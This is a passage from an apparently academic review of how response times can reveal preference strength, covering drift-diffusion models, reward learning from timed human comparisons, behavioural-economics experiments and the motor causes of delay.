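With the stronger assumption that utility differences vary in the same way for every pair of options, the helper can also predict how often the person would choose coffee over camomile. Most standard economic models of choice already make this assumption. The helper first finds the time within which the person makes 1/(2 × 0.75), or two-thirds, of their choices of camomile over water. If the person makes 71% of their choices of coffee over water within that time, the prediction is 0.8 × 0.71, or about 57%. To make the same prediction without response times, the helper would also have to specify the exact distribution of the noise.

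### A person who is still finding out

Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki proposed an explanation in 2018 for the regularity that the chronometric function describes. In their model, the person doesn't initially know how much each option is worth to them. They learn by sampling noisy evidence, and each further moment of sampling carries a penalty. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues summarise why a long delay then indicates a close choice. Balanced evidence means little early on, when the person has gathered little evidence, but if it is still balanced after a long time, this suggests that the options are close and that there is little to gain from continuing.

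Suppose the person initially expects the utility difference to be around zero, with a standard deviation of 2, and the evidence has the usual noise of 1. By Bayes' rule, if the evidence is perfectly balanced after a quarter of a second, the standard deviation of their belief is still 1.41, so there may well be a large difference they have not yet found. If it is still balanced after four seconds, the standard deviation is 0.49. The person should therefore need less evidence to stop as time passes, so the thresholds in this model fall towards zero.

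Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025), in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, report the main finding of Fudenberg and colleagues, that accuracy at each response time follows the shape of the threshold. Slow choices are as accurate as fast ones if the threshold is constant, and less accurate if it falls. With a falling threshold, a person in this model who deliberates for a long time is more likely to take the drink they like less, but they lose little on average because the drinks are probably close in value.

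An observer can also calculate how strongly a delay points to a close choice when the threshold is fixed. With noise of 1, a decision time t is more likely under a drift rate μ1 than under μ2 by a factor of

[cosh(θμ1) / cosh(θμ2)] × exp((μ2² − μ1²)t / 2)

where cosh(x) is the average of eˣ and e⁻ˣ. At the earlier baseline threshold of 1.25, a decision that takes 2 seconds is about nine times as likely under a drift rate of 0.2 as under a drift rate of 2. That would be fairly strong evidence of weak preference, but it depends on knowing the threshold. If the person might instead have had a drift rate of 2 and the cautious threshold of 3.06, the evidence points the other way. A 2-second decision is 1.7 times as likely for that cautious person as for the one with the weak preference.

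### Estimating strength from a ratio

Recent methods estimate the size of a utility difference as well as its direction. Echenique and colleagues start from the ratio of the average choice to the average response time. They code coffee as +1 and camomile as −1, so the average choice is close to 1 for someone who nearly always takes coffee and 0 for someone who takes each drink half the time. For each choice z with response time t, they calculate

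(t/2)g² − zg

where g is a candidate value for the ratio. Averaged over many choices, this expression is smallest when g equals the average choice divided by the average time. In practice g is a function of the options' features and of some unknown preference parameters, such as how much a person discounts money that arrives later, and the analyst looks for the parameters that minimise the total. The method works for any model of choice that predicts this ratio.

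In the drift-diffusion model, the average choice is tanh(θμ/σ²) and the average decision time is (θ/μ) tanh(θμ/σ²), so the ratio of average choice to average decision time is μ/θ. An analyst who knows the threshold θ and the sensitivity can calculate the utility difference from this ratio.

The table below applies the ratio to the invented people from the previous section, who all had an average response time of 1.93 seconds except at baseline. The estimates are those of an analyst who has unlimited data and believes that everyone has the baseline sensitivity of 1, threshold of 1.25 and non-decision time of 0.4 seconds. The table also gives the estimate the same analyst would make from choices alone.

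| Cause of delay | True utility difference | Estimate from choices alone | Estimate from choices and times |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Weak preference | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Poor view | 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Caution | 2 | 4.9 | 0.8 |
| Slow execution | 2 | 2 | 0.8 |

Adding response times worsens the estimate for the person with the stiff hand. That person chooses exactly as they would at baseline, so choices alone give the right estimate, but an analyst who also uses the times mistakes stiffness for a weaker preference. For the cautious person, the estimates with and without response times are both wrong, in opposite directions. If the two estimates disagree in this way, the analyst has reason to suspect that the assumed threshold or non-decision time is wrong. A poor view doesn't make them disagree, because it changes choices and times together exactly as a weak preference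 would.

When the assumptions hold, an analyst who uses response times needs much less data. At baseline, a person with a utility difference of 2 takes the worse drink about 7 times in 1,000, and a person with a difference of 3 does so about once in 2,000, so telling them apart from choices alone would take a great many trials. Their average decision times are 0.62 and 0.42 seconds, which the analyst could distinguish with far fewer trials.

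Echenique and colleagues prove that when utility depends linearly on the options' features, their estimation error, measured in a way suited to predicting preferences, falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of choices. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, a later paper by the same three authors and a colleague, notes that this result assumes the threshold is known. Echenique and colleagues tested the method on an experiment by Amasino and colleagues about choosing between money now and more money later. For each participant, they fitted the model to 100 choices and tested it on 40, and it predicted 94% of the test choices correctly. It was more accurate than a model fitted to choices alone, and it implied that people discount future money less steeply. About 95% of the response times fell within one standard deviation of the predicted mean, which suggests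 that the model, if anything, overestimated how much the times would vary. Because they fitted each participant separately, differences in speed or caution could not distort comparisons between participants.

### Learning rewards from comparisons

Developers of AI systems have a practical use for such methods. They commonly fit reward models to people's comparisons using the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of choosing one item over another is

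1 / (1 + exp(−d))

where d is the difference between the items' rewards. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, point out that the drift-diffusion model reduces to this when the analyst ignores the times. Its formula for accuracy is the same, with d equal to 2θμ/σ². A developer who already uses Bradley–Terry can therefore add response times without changing their assumptions about choices.

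Sawarni and colleagues prove that when rewards are linear in the items' features, the variance of the choice-only estimate grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, because nearly unanimous choices carry little information about strength of preference. When the estimate also uses response times, its variance grows only polynomially. In their method, the analyst first makes rough estimates of the reward difference and the average decision time for each comparison, then uses both in a formula designed so that small errors in the rough estimates have almost no effect on the final one, a property called Neyman orthogonality.

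In one simulation, a randomly generated neural network supplied the true rewards for 2,000 comparisons. Using response times reduced the mean squared error from 13.1 to 9.3 at a threshold of 0.5, and from 20.2 to 10.1 at a threshold of 2.5. The reward a system would lose by following the estimates instead of the truth also fell, by about 15% at the lower threshold and 18% at the higher one. A further test used real images and captions, but a computer model supplied the preferences and a drift-diffusion process generated the times. All the experiments therefore show how much response times would help if people behaved as the drift-diffusion model assumes, but provide no evidence that people do.

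Sawarni and colleagues treat the threshold as known in their main results. If it is unknown but constant, the method recovers the rewards divided by the threshold, which is enough to rank items. They also assume that everyone shares one reward function and that the features in the data capture any differences between people.

They also claim that a small mistake about non-decision time has only a second-order effect on the estimated rewards. This seems too optimistic, because orthogonality protects against a bad estimate of the average time but not against errors in the recorded times themselves. If the analyst fails to subtract an extra ε seconds from every recorded time, the average is also too long by ε. For a comparison with true reward difference r and true average decision time t, their formula is then minimised at r × t/(t + ε). For small ε, this estimate is too low by a proportion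 of about ε/t, which is a first-order error. With a decision time of 0.62 seconds and an extra 0.91 seconds for the stiff hand, the formula gives 0.8 instead of 2, as in the table above.

*ResponseRank* uses the order of response times within groups of comparisons, so it doesn't need an exact relationship between time and strength of preference. Each group contains comparisons whose times should be comparable, for example all those by one annotator, and is ranked from fastest to slowest. The reward model then learns to predict both the chosen item and the ranking, so that faster choices correspond to larger reward differences. An annotator who is cautious or slow to click on every comparison therefore causes no problem, and the analyst doesn't need to estimate anyone's threshold or non-decision time. In simulations where each group had its own speed, the method matched the accuracy of Bradley–Terry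 with 61–83% of the data. Another method, which assumed one formula for everybody, did worse than using no response times.

### Averaging over people who disagree

The 100 evenings at the start of this section could instead be 100 people, of whom 60 slightly prefer coffee and 40 strongly prefer camomile. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to their pooled choices would favour coffee, although camomile would give the group more utility on average. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* uses response times to recover the average preference, even if each person is anonymous and makes only one choice.

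The method gives each choice a weight that depends on its speed, positive for coffee and negative for camomile, and then averages the weights. The paper derives the only smooth weighting function that makes this average equal the true average drift rate for any mixture of people. With noise of 1 and a threshold of 1.25, a choice of coffee has a weight of about 3.4 if it takes 0.3 seconds, 0.47 if it takes 1 second, and 0.04 if it takes 2 seconds. Quick choices get more weight because they are much more likely to come from people with strong preferences.

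The weights depend on the threshold, which the method estimates from the fastest responses. How often these occur depends mainly on how far the running total has to travel to reach the threshold, and hardly at all on how strong anyone's preference is. The main results assume that everyone has the same threshold and spends the whole response time deciding, although the paper discusses how to relax these assumptions.

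In simulations, the new method's error kept falling as data were added, while Bradley–Terry's stopped falling after a certain amount. The paper also pooled 13,793 choices about money by 98 people, from Amasino and colleagues, and treated them as anonymous. It tried to recover the average weights that people gave to amount and delay, as estimated from each person's own choices. Only the ratio of the two weights was comparable between methods, so the paper measured the angle between the estimated and target directions. With 5,000 choices, the cosine of this angle was about 0.998 using response times and 0.993 to 0.994 without them, or errors of roughly 4 degrees and 6 to 7 degrees. The improvement was small because choices alone already gave a close estimate.

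Assuming a common threshold has ethical as well as statistical consequences. To average people's utilities, the analyst has to put them on a common scale, which here is speed. More cautious people take longer to choose, so their choices receive less weight, however much they care about the outcome. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues make a similar point about applying their theorem to a population. The analyst must assume that the relationship between utility and time varies between people only in limited ways, which amounts to assuming that people's utilities are comparable.

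### When the item was hard to read

A person may answer slowly because the print is small, even if they have a clear preference once they have read it. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues acknowledge that separating response time in their sense from reading time remains a challenge. For a single pair of options, their main theorem usually still holds, because the person has to read both labels before choosing either cup, which delays both choices equally. Comparisons between pairs are much less reliable. In the example with water, the relevant times were 0.8 seconds for coffee and 1.1 for camomile, so the person seemed to prefer coffee. If the camomile label took 0.4 seconds longer to read, the corrected time for camomile would be 0.7 seconds, and the conclusion would reverse.

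In the model of Fudenberg and colleagues, a hard-to-read label would give noisier evidence. If the noise were 3 instead of 1, the standard deviation of the person's belief after four seconds of balanced evidence would be 1.2 instead of 0.49. The options might still be far apart in value, and the long delay would mostly reflect how little the person had learned. An observer who didn't know the label was hard to read would wrongly conclude that the choice was close.

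Methods that estimate strength from the ratio of choices to times will estimate a true difference of 2 as 0.2 if the small print lowers the person's sensitivity, or as 0.8 if it adds 0.91 seconds of reading to their non-decision time. Both errors understate the preference, and collecting more data does not correct either. Sawarni and colleagues note that non-decision time may depend on the text when people compare pieces of writing. A reward model that also takes the text as input could then learn that people are nearly indifferent between long or difficult answers, when they only took longer to read them.

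Averaging over people has the same weakness. A choice that took 0.3 seconds to make but another second to read would get a weight of about 0.23 instead of 3.4. People who read slowly or received difficult items would have little influence on the average. The threshold estimate would also be less accurate, because it depends on very fast responses and reading time removes them. With 5,000 choices and the settings used in the paper's experiments, an uncorrected 0.4 seconds in every response would add about 4.2 to an estimated threshold that should be 1.25.

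*ResponseRank* can reduce the problem by grouping items that take about equally long to read. If a group mixes easy and difficult texts, the difficult ones would rank lowest and look like weak preferences. The paper tried to prevent this in its test on MultiPref, a collection of comparisons between AI-written texts by 227 crowdworkers, by accounting for the annotator and dividing the comparisons into eight bands by length. Even so, response times gave poor results. Measuring strength by the agreement between the four annotators who judged each pair instead improved the score on a separate benchmark by 3 percentage points over Bradley–Terry. The paper suggests that the times were uninformative because annotators also had to rate the strength of their preference, judge several qualities of each text and write justifications, all of which may have added to the recorded time. The analyst has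 only a total for each comparison and can't separate the time spent reading, doing these extra tasks and choosing between the texts.

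## Choice experiments that control or manipulate the cause of delay

An experimenter can change one possible cause of delay and measure the effect on people's choices and response times, which is impossible with response times that have already been recorded. Such experiments have tested whether slow choices go with weak preferences, and whether the drift-diffusion model can be used to distinguish difficulty, caution and slow movement when the experimenter knows which of them changed.

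### Selfish choices that only looked faster

Many psychologists think people decide in two ways, by quick intuition and by slower deliberation. Some have reasoned backwards from this and treated quick choices as intuitive. Krajbich and colleagues objected that people also choose quickly when they strongly prefer one option, and used three data sets to show how much this matters.

In the dictator game, 25 people each made 70 choices between two ways of dividing money between themselves and an anonymous partner. One option in each pair was selfish, giving more to the chooser and less to the partner than the other option did. People took 2,822 milliseconds over selfish choices and 3,100 over generous ones (averages of each person's median), a statistically significant difference. Someone who assumed that fast choices are intuitive could have concluded that people are instinctively selfish.

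But people chose the selfish option 64% of the time, and the more often someone chose selfishly, the slower their generous choices were compared with their selfish ones (a correlation of 0.6). For people who chose each kind of option about half the time, the difference in speed was close to zero.

The researchers then used each person's choices to estimate how much weight that person gave to the partner's money, with separate weights for when the chooser would end up richer than the partner and when the chooser would end up poorer. From these weights they calculated the difference in utility between the options in each pair. People chose faster when this difference was larger, and at any given difference their selfish and generous choices took about the same time. This removes the evidence for a gap in speed between the two kinds of choice, though a sample of 25 people is too small to rule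 out a slight one.

### How the choice of options creates a difference in speed

An experimenter can accidentally produce a gap like this. Suppose someone prefers a good coffee to a cheap camomile by 2 units of utility and a good camomile to an instant coffee by 0.5, and an experimenter offers them each pair equally often. With the threshold of 1.25 and non-decision time of 0.4 seconds used earlier, the drift-diffusion model predicts an average response time of 1.02 seconds for the first pair and 1.79 seconds for the second, whichever drink the person takes. Most coffee choices come from the first pair, so coffee choices average 1.16 seconds and camomile choices 1.78.

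Another experimenter who happened to pick a camomile that wins by 2 and a coffee that wins by 0.5 would find the opposite. Neither result would show that the person has a faster mental process for one kind of drink. Krajbich and colleagues make the same argument with two imaginary experimenters who choose different ales and bourbons.

They demonstrated the effect with data from an earlier experiment in which 41 people each made 216 choices between $25 at once and an equal or larger amount after 7 to 200 days. In the original, well-balanced design, people took the immediate money 53% of the time, and took about as long to choose it (1,169 milliseconds) as to choose the delayed money (1,229). Krajbich and colleagues then kept only 140 of the choices, selected so that the immediate money would look attractive to a typical person. In this subset of the same responses, people chose the immediate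 money 68% of the time, and did so significantly faster than they chose the delayed money (1,152 milliseconds against 1,257). Once the analysis accounted for how far apart the two options were in value, the difference in speed disappeared.

The same choice can also be easy for one person and hard for another. The researchers calculated the present value of a delayed payment with a standard formula,

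value = x / (1 + kt)

where x is the amount in dollars, t is the delay in days and k measures how steeply the person discounts the future. At a k of 0.01, which another study had found to be typical, $40 in 60 days is worth exactly $25 now, so a typical person should find this choice slow. Someone with a k of 0.05 values the delayed money at $10 and should quickly take the cash, while someone with a k of 0.002 values it at about $36 and should quickly decide to wait. An experiment with more impatient people in it will therefore tend to find that impatient choices are fast.

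### Reversing a finding about cooperation

Rand, Greene and Nowak reported in 2012 that people who decided quickly gave more money to a common pot, and they took this as a sign that cooperation is intuitive. Krajbich and colleagues repeated the experiment at three levels of return. Each person in a group of four received 40 units and decided how many to contribute. Every unit contributed gave each member of the group, including the contributor, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9 units back. Raising the return from 0.3 to 0.9 therefore cut the contributor's loss on each unit from 0.7 to 0.1 and tripled the others' gain.

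The analysis included 175 people who had answered two questions about the rules correctly, and each made a decision at all three levels.

| Return to each member per unit | Average contribution | Quicker half of people | Slower half of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 25% | 14% | 38% |
| 0.5 (as in the original study) | 47% | 43% | 53% |
| 0.9 | 63% | 70% | 58% |

At a return of 0.9 the quicker people gave more, as in the original study, and at 0.3 they gave much less. At 0.5, the level that Rand and colleagues had used, the original result did not replicate. The quicker people gave less, but the difference was not significant. Krajbich and colleagues explain this by noting that people contributed slightly more than half their money in the original study and slightly less than half in theirs. That fits their rule that people choose the more popular option faster, but a non-significant trend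 is weak evidence for the rule, and the results at 0.3 and 0.9 support it better.

The quick and slow people in this comparison may also differ in other ways, such as how fast they read and type. But the same people took part at every level, so a fixed difference like that would push the result in the same direction each time. It could not by itself make the quicker half less generous at one level and more generous at another.

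In all three data sets, people usually chose faster when the options differed more in value to them. This supports reasoning from preference to speed more than it supports reasoning from speed back to preference. In the dictator game and the choices about delayed money, the researchers estimated the strength of each preference from what people chose, not from how long they took.

### A reply from researchers who study intuition

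In their commentary on this work, *Rethinking fast and slow*, Pennycook, Fugelsang and colleagues (2016) accept that speed alone does not show that a response is intuitive. They point out that many researchers who believe in two kinds of thinking already reject this inference, which they call the labelling fallacy. Intuition can produce correct answers, and deliberation can produce biased ones. The theories they defend hold that people start to deliberate when they notice a conflict between two initial answers.

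Their main evidence comes from problems that set statistics against a stereotype. Participants might learn that there is a 99.5% chance that Paul is a nurse, and then read a description that makes him sound like a doctor. De Neys and Glumicic found that most people go with the description, but take roughly five seconds longer to do so than when the description and the statistics agree. People slowed down on the conflicting problems whichever answer they gave. This compares two versions of a problem that the experimenters deliberately made different, so it avoids the mistake of comparing two kinds of answer.

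Pennycook and colleagues concede that a model of accumulating evidence also predicts slower responses when the evidence conflicts. They think another result is harder for such models to explain. When experimenters made the statistics less extreme, with groups of 700 and 300 people instead of 995 and 5, the conflict slowed stereotyped answers less but people took just as long to give answers that followed the statistics.

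On their account, people who follow the statistics spend most of the extra time overriding the stereotype, which is equally strong in both versions. Some people who follow the stereotype never notice the conflict, and more of them miss it when the statistics are moderate. The commentary doesn't fit an accumulation model to these data, so one might still explain them. It makes a good case that response times are more informative when an experimenter compares conditions, but the experimenter then has to know how the difference between the conditions affected participants.

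### Changing difficulty, caution and movement separately

In a 2004 study, Voss, Rothermund and Voss tested whether the quantities in the drift-diffusion model change with the things they are supposed to represent. Dutilh and colleagues describe it as one of the earliest systematic checks of this kind. Thirty-six students looked at squares made up of orange and blue pixels and pressed one of two keys to show which colour was more common. In the standard condition, the colours were in a ratio of 53 to 47. The other three conditions each changed one thing. One used a ratio of 51.5 to 48.5, which made the more common colour harder to identify. Another encouraged caution by doubling the time limit and telling the students to avoid mistakes. The third slowed the movement by having the students use one finger for both keys.

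| Condition | Distance between thresholds | Drift rate (orange / blue) | Non-decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.18 | 0.89 / 1.03 | 0.47 s |
| Harder colours | 1.19 | 0.46 / 0.57 | 0.47 s |
| Caution | 1.37 | 0.91 / 1.18 | 0.52 s |
| One finger | 1.16 | 1.02 / 1.41 | 0.73 s |

The figures are averages of separate estimates for each student. The distance between thresholds is twice θ, and the drift rates omit the sign that distinguishes the two colours.

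Each change had its intended effect. Harder colours roughly halved the drift rate and left the other quantities almost unchanged. The more cautious students had thresholds 16% further apart, and using one finger added about a quarter of a second to non-decision time.

Caution also had the unintended effect of adding 0.05 seconds to non-decision time. By the formula for mean decision time, the changes in threshold and drift rate would have added roughly 0.09 seconds. More than a third of the cautious students' extra time was therefore assigned to the part of the model meant to represent seeing and moving. An analyst who knew only these estimates would have thought that the students were moving slightly more slowly.

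The experimenters suggested that the students' hands may have been slower, because people are likely to press a key less quickly when they are not under time pressure. They could not easily explain why, in the one-finger condition, the starting point also moved towards orange and the drift rate for blue squares increased.

A second experiment with 24 students changed the rewards. For one colour, a correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 5, while for the other, a correct answer earned 5 and a wrong one lost 10. The starting point moved towards the better-rewarded answer. No other quantity changed significantly, although with 12 students in each group the experiment could have missed moderate effects. The points gave the students a reason to favour one answer but did not affect what they saw. Models of value-based choice represent utility in the drift rate, so an analyst who looked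 for students' preferences only in the drift rate would have missed the effect of the reward.

### Selective influence

These experiments depend on selective influence, the assumption that an experimental change alters only one component of the process. *Vision for the blind* traces the term to Sternberg, who studied mental processes as a sequence of stages and assumed that each change affected only one stage. In the drift-diffusion model, the components are parameters. *Support for the Time-Varying Drift Rate Model of Perceptual Discrimination* gives the strict form of the assumption, in which how easy the options are to distinguish should affect only the drift rate, instructions to be fast or accurate only the threshold, and making the response physically harder only the non-decision time.

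This is an assumption about people as well as a model. Participants told to be careful may concentrate harder or move more gently as well as wait for more evidence. If the estimate of their non-decision time rises, the model may have counted some decision time as non-decision time, or they may really have moved more slowly, and the estimate alone cannot distinguish the two. The experiment therefore tests the model and the manipulation together, and an unexpected result does not show which of them failed.

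### Seventeen teams and fourteen data sets

Dutilh and colleagues turned the problem into a blind test. Twenty students watched clouds of 120 moving dots and judged whether the overall movement was left or right. On easy trials 20% of the dots moved together, and on hard trials only 10% did. In some blocks of trials the students saw a "too slow" message if they took more than 0.8 seconds, and in others they saw one when they made a mistake. In some blocks one direction was also twice as common as the other, to encourage a bias towards it.

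The organisers put together 14 data sets from these trials. Each had two conditions, A and B, which could differ in any combination of ease, caution and bias, or not differ. Seventeen teams of experts then had to decide whether each of these components, and non-decision time, was higher in A, higher in B or the same in both. The organisers had never deliberately changed non-decision time. The teams didn't know how the experiment worked beyond the type of task, and no two used the same method of analysis.

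On average, the teams gave the intended answer to 71% of the 56 questions, with scores ranging from 62% to 84%. A team that answered "the same in both" every time would have scored 52%, because that was the intended answer to 29 of the questions. The experts clearly learned something from the data, but their average was only about 19 percentage points above that baseline.

The most accurate team made nine errors. It used EZ2, a simple method that estimates the parameters of a basic drift-diffusion model from the means and variances of response times and the proportion of correct answers. Averaged across teams, the basic drift-diffusion model scored 74% and the full version, in which drift rate and starting point vary from trial to trial, scored 73%. The linear ballistic accumulator scored 66%. Two teams that fitted no model, relying on summary statistics and their experience of how such models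 behave, scored 74%.

Dutilh and colleagues think EZ2 did well because it uses the whole range of response times. Other methods depend more on the fastest responses, which vary more by chance and so make it easier to find a difference where none exists. But only one team used EZ2, and each team chose its own method, so EZ2's success may partly reflect the team that used it. Dutilh and colleagues also expect complex models to do better in experiments with more than two conditions.

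The teams made their most systematic errors in the nine data sets where caution differed. Those using a drift-diffusion model tended to report that non-decision time had changed too, as in the earlier experiment with coloured squares. Those using the linear ballistic accumulator often reported that the task had become easier or harder. The best drift-diffusion team scored 93% when the organisers left out the questions about non-decision time, but the organisers chose this comparison after seeing the results and advise readers not to rely on it.

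Most teams also did not detect bias in three data sets. In each, the condition with bias was also the one with instructions to be accurate. The students' answers showed no sign of bias in that condition, so there was probably nothing for the teams to find. The answer key recorded what the organisers had done to the students, and in these cases it seems to have been wrong about how the students reacted.

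### How the score depends on the answer key

Under the original key, instructions to be accurate changed only caution, an assumption called selective influence. Some teams wrote to the organisers to question this assumption before submitting their answers. Dutilh and colleagues therefore marked the same answers again with two other keys, one in which the instructions also affected ease and one in which they also affected non-decision time.

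| Method | Caution only | Caution and ease | Caution and non-decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EZ2 (one team) | 84% | 80% | 68% |
| Basic drift-diffusion (five teams, including EZ2) | 74% | 78% | 83% |
| Full drift-diffusion (five teams) | 73% | 77% | 78% |
| Linear ballistic accumulator (five teams) | 66% | 76% | 56% |
| Summary statistics (two teams) | 74% | 84% | 66% |

The middle column leaves out three data sets in which caution and ease changed in opposite directions, because the right answer would be unclear.

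EZ2 gives the same answers in the first and last columns, but its score is the highest in the first and one of the lower ones in the last. To say which method is best at finding the cause of a delay, one must first decide how the instructions affected the students, and the data used to compare the methods cannot show that on their own.

The organisers suggest that the middle key may be closest to the truth, because every type of method does fairly well on it. They report an average score of 85% with that key, but the individual scores in their table average about 78%, compared with 75% for the same data sets with the original key. This small improvement is little reason to prefer one key to another.

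### What instructions to be careful change

*Vision for the blind* looks for a cause in the task itself. People seem to combine information over roughly 400 milliseconds to see an overall direction in a cloud of dots, but the standard model assumes that evidence arrives at full strength from the start. Fitted to the data from the whole experiment, the standard model gives non-decision times of 254 milliseconds under instructions to be fast and 270 under instructions to be accurate. When a revised model lets the evidence build up gradually, the estimates are 183 and 180 milliseconds, and the difference is no longer significant. The apparent effect of caution on non-decision time may therefore come from a wrong assumption about how people see moving dots.

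Caution still had a significant effect on drift rate in the revised model. In the standard model, drift rates were 14% higher on hard trials and 16% higher on easy ones when the students were trying to be accurate. In a choice between drinks, an analyst who assumed a fixed sensitivity would interpret the same increase as a stronger preference, when the person had only become more careful.

*Qualitative speed-accuracy tradeoff effects that cannot be explained by the diffusion model* (Rafiei and Rahnev, 2021) provides the strongest evidence against selective influence. Twenty people each made 5,000 judgements about which way a striped patch was tilted, under five instructions ranging from "extremely fast" to "extremely slow" and at five levels of contrast. The main analysis left out five people who could not respond quickly enough in the fastest condition. When the instructions were allowed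 to affect only the threshold, the diffusion model failed to reproduce several clear patterns. One was that, as people took more care, their mistakes went from being faster than their correct answers to being slower.

They then fitted every combination of instruction and contrast separately. From the "fast" to the "extremely slow" instructions, drift rate rose by 2.89 standard deviations, threshold by 2.45 and non-decision time by 1.85. The instructions therefore changed drift rate at least as much as threshold, which is supposed to represent caution. Even this very flexible model fitted the data imperfectly, so the individual estimates are open to doubt, but they are hard to reconcile with selective influence.

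The effect of asking people to be accurate may depend on practice. In *Dissociable mechanisms of speed-accuracy tradeoff during visual perceptual learning*, people trained on a similar task with moving dots over several sessions. Asking for accuracy raised the threshold throughout training, but raised drift rate and non-decision time only at the beginning.

### Applying these methods to a single pause

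These experiments give a helper watching someone reach for a cup some idea of how much several of the causes slow a choice, at least on a screen. To infer the cause of a pause with Bayes' rule, the helper would also need to know how common each cause is in the kitchen, which no laboratory experiment can measure.

The methods for working backwards need far more data than the helper has. The experiment with coloured squares used 40 trials per student in each condition and averaged the estimates over 36 students. Dutilh and colleagues gave their teams data from 20 people, with up to about 300 trials from each in most conditions. The teams could calculate how often people were right and how widely their times varied, and compare conditions. The helper has only one two-second pause, which is too little to measure variation, and no second condition for comparison.

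Dutilh and colleagues also gave each student 400 practice trials before the experiment. A person who faces two cups in an unfamiliar arrangement is more like someone at the start of training, when being careful seems to affect every part of the process.

The teams also knew that only four components were in question, and every trial began with a signal and ended with a key press or a time limit. The helper has to consider distraction and courtesy as well, and may not know when the person began to choose.

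Even a team with a perfect score could not have told a weak preference from a poor view, because both lower the drift rate and would count as a change in ease. The organisers could tell hard trials from easy ones without looking at the responses, because they knew which way the dots were moving and how many moved together, but there is no similar measure of how strongly a person prefers coffee to camomile.

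None of these experiments manipulated goal ambiguity. The dictator game comes closest, because it sets a person's own gain against someone else's. Krajbich and colleagues used the same weights for all 70 of a person's choices. If someone wavered over how generous to be, these weights would average out the wavering, and some of their slow choices would seem to come from weak preference.

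## Separating perception, effort and motor noise in continuous movement

A key press gives an experimenter one response time per choice, but tracking a reach records the hand's position throughout. A motion tracker that takes 130 readings a second, the rate in one of the experiments below, would record the two-second stop over the kitchen table as 260 positions, along with the hand's slowing beforehand and its movement afterwards. This detail lets researchers separate some causes of delay that look the same in response times. They still can't treat the movement as free of preference, because people also tend to move faster towards things they value.

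### Distance, target size and movement time

People take longer to reach small or distant things even when they have no doubt about what they want. Fitts's law, which the psychologist Paul Fitts proposed in 1954, describes this as

MT = a + b log2(2D/W)

where MT is the movement time, D is the distance to the target and W is the target's width. Researchers estimate a and b for a particular person and kind of movement. The logarithm measures the difficulty of the reach in bits.

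Suppose the coffee is 32 cm away and the person can grasp it anywhere within a 4 cm space. Then 2D/W is 16 and the difficulty is 4 bits. If a tall glass leaves only 1 cm to aim for, 2D/W is 64 and the difficulty rises to 6 bits. With b at 0.1 seconds per bit, the two extra bits add 0.2 seconds to the reach. For a stiff hand with b at 0.3, they would add 0.6 seconds.

Fitts's law is much better at explaining a slow reach than a long stop in the middle of one. If each bit of difficulty adds 0.1 seconds, a two-second delay would require 20 extra bits, or a target about a million times narrower.

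Noise in the muscles is probably a major reason for the slowing. Schultheis, Straub and Rothkopf (2021) explain in *Inverse Optimal Control Adapted to the Noise Characteristics of the Human Sensorimotor System* that the random variation in a movement grows in proportion to the strength of the signal that drives it. A fast reach needs strong signals, which make it less accurate, so someone aiming at a narrow target does better to slow down.

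### Preparing a movement and starting it

Reaction time can include more than the time people take to prepare a movement. In an experiment that Rosenbaum published in 1980, participants saw letters indicating which of eight targets to move to, such as F for forwards and B for backwards. They started sooner if they had seen some of the letters in advance, and many researchers concluded that people need time to specify each feature of a movement. Haith and Bestmann (2018), in *Preparation of Movement*, repeat an objection that Goodman and Kelso made in 1980. Reaction times in such tasks are often 500 to 700 milliseconds, and working out what the letters mean could account for much of that. When a cue simply marks the place to reach for, knowing it in advance saves only 50 to 100 milliseconds. Researchers may therefore have attributed a delay to movement planning when it came from understanding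 the instructions.

A more direct method is to control how long people have to prepare and measure how well they move. Haith and Bestmann describe a 2016 experiment by Haith, Pakpoor and Krakauer that did this. In one condition, participants reached for a target as soon as it appeared. In the other, they heard four evenly spaced tones and had to start moving on the fourth, while the experimenters varied how long before that tone the target appeared. Participants could reliably start in the right direction if they had at least 150 milliseconds to prepare. When they were free to choose when to start, they waited about 80 milliseconds longer, around a third of their reaction time.

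People in the free condition also sometimes set off too early and in the wrong direction. Such mistakes should be rare if a movement can begin only when it is ready. Haith and Bestmann conclude that a process separate from preparation starts the movement, and that the usual delay keeps people from moving before they have prepared.

Weinberg objected that people take longer over harder tasks, which seems to require some link between preparing a movement and starting it. In *Response to Weinberg Journal Club*, Haith, Pakpoor and Krakauer suggest instead that the motor system keeps a movement ready that suits the current state of the decision, and that the person starts it once they commit to a choice, however long that takes. Someone whose hand is waiting over the table could therefore be ready to take the coffee while still deciding. They also suggest that the delay they measured, 78 milliseconds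 on average, may be related to the non-decision time in models of choice. In an experiment by Resulaj and colleagues, non-decision time was 82 milliseconds longer when people could respond freely than when they had to respond at a set moment.

The same two conditions can test whether a slow person is hesitant. Hardwick, Forrence and colleagues (2022) used them with 54 people aged 21 to 80 in *Age-related increases in reaction time result from slower preparation, not delayed initiation*. If older people start later out of caution, the gap between being ready and starting should widen with age. On average, participants needed 195 milliseconds to prepare and started after 290. Both times increased with age, but the gap of about 90 milliseconds stayed the same. The older participants were slower to process the target and prepare the movement, but no more reluctant to begin it. For this simple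 task, the experiment can therefore distinguish slower preparation from caution, which speed and accuracy alone could not do for the imaginary men of 73 and 22.

Across individuals, the gap ranged from 39 to 156 milliseconds, with both extremes among people in their fifties. People who prepared slowly also tended to start later, and the standard deviations that Hardwick and colleagues report imply a correlation of about 0.6 between the two times. Haith and colleagues had already pointed out, about a weaker correlation in their own data, that someone who is generally slow to prepare would also start later on average even if the two processes were independent. The correlation is therefore not clear support for Weinberg.

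An upcoming movement can also affect when a person starts. In *Dissociating the Impact of Movement Time and Energy Costs on Decision-Making*, participants already knew which target to reach for, so they didn't have to choose. On average, they started after 420 milliseconds under ordinary conditions, 475 when the reach would last longer, and 414 when it would take more energy. The higher energy requirement made no significant difference for 23 of the 31 participants. An analyst who assumed a fixed non-decision time would attribute the extra 55 milliseconds before longer reaches to a harder choice.

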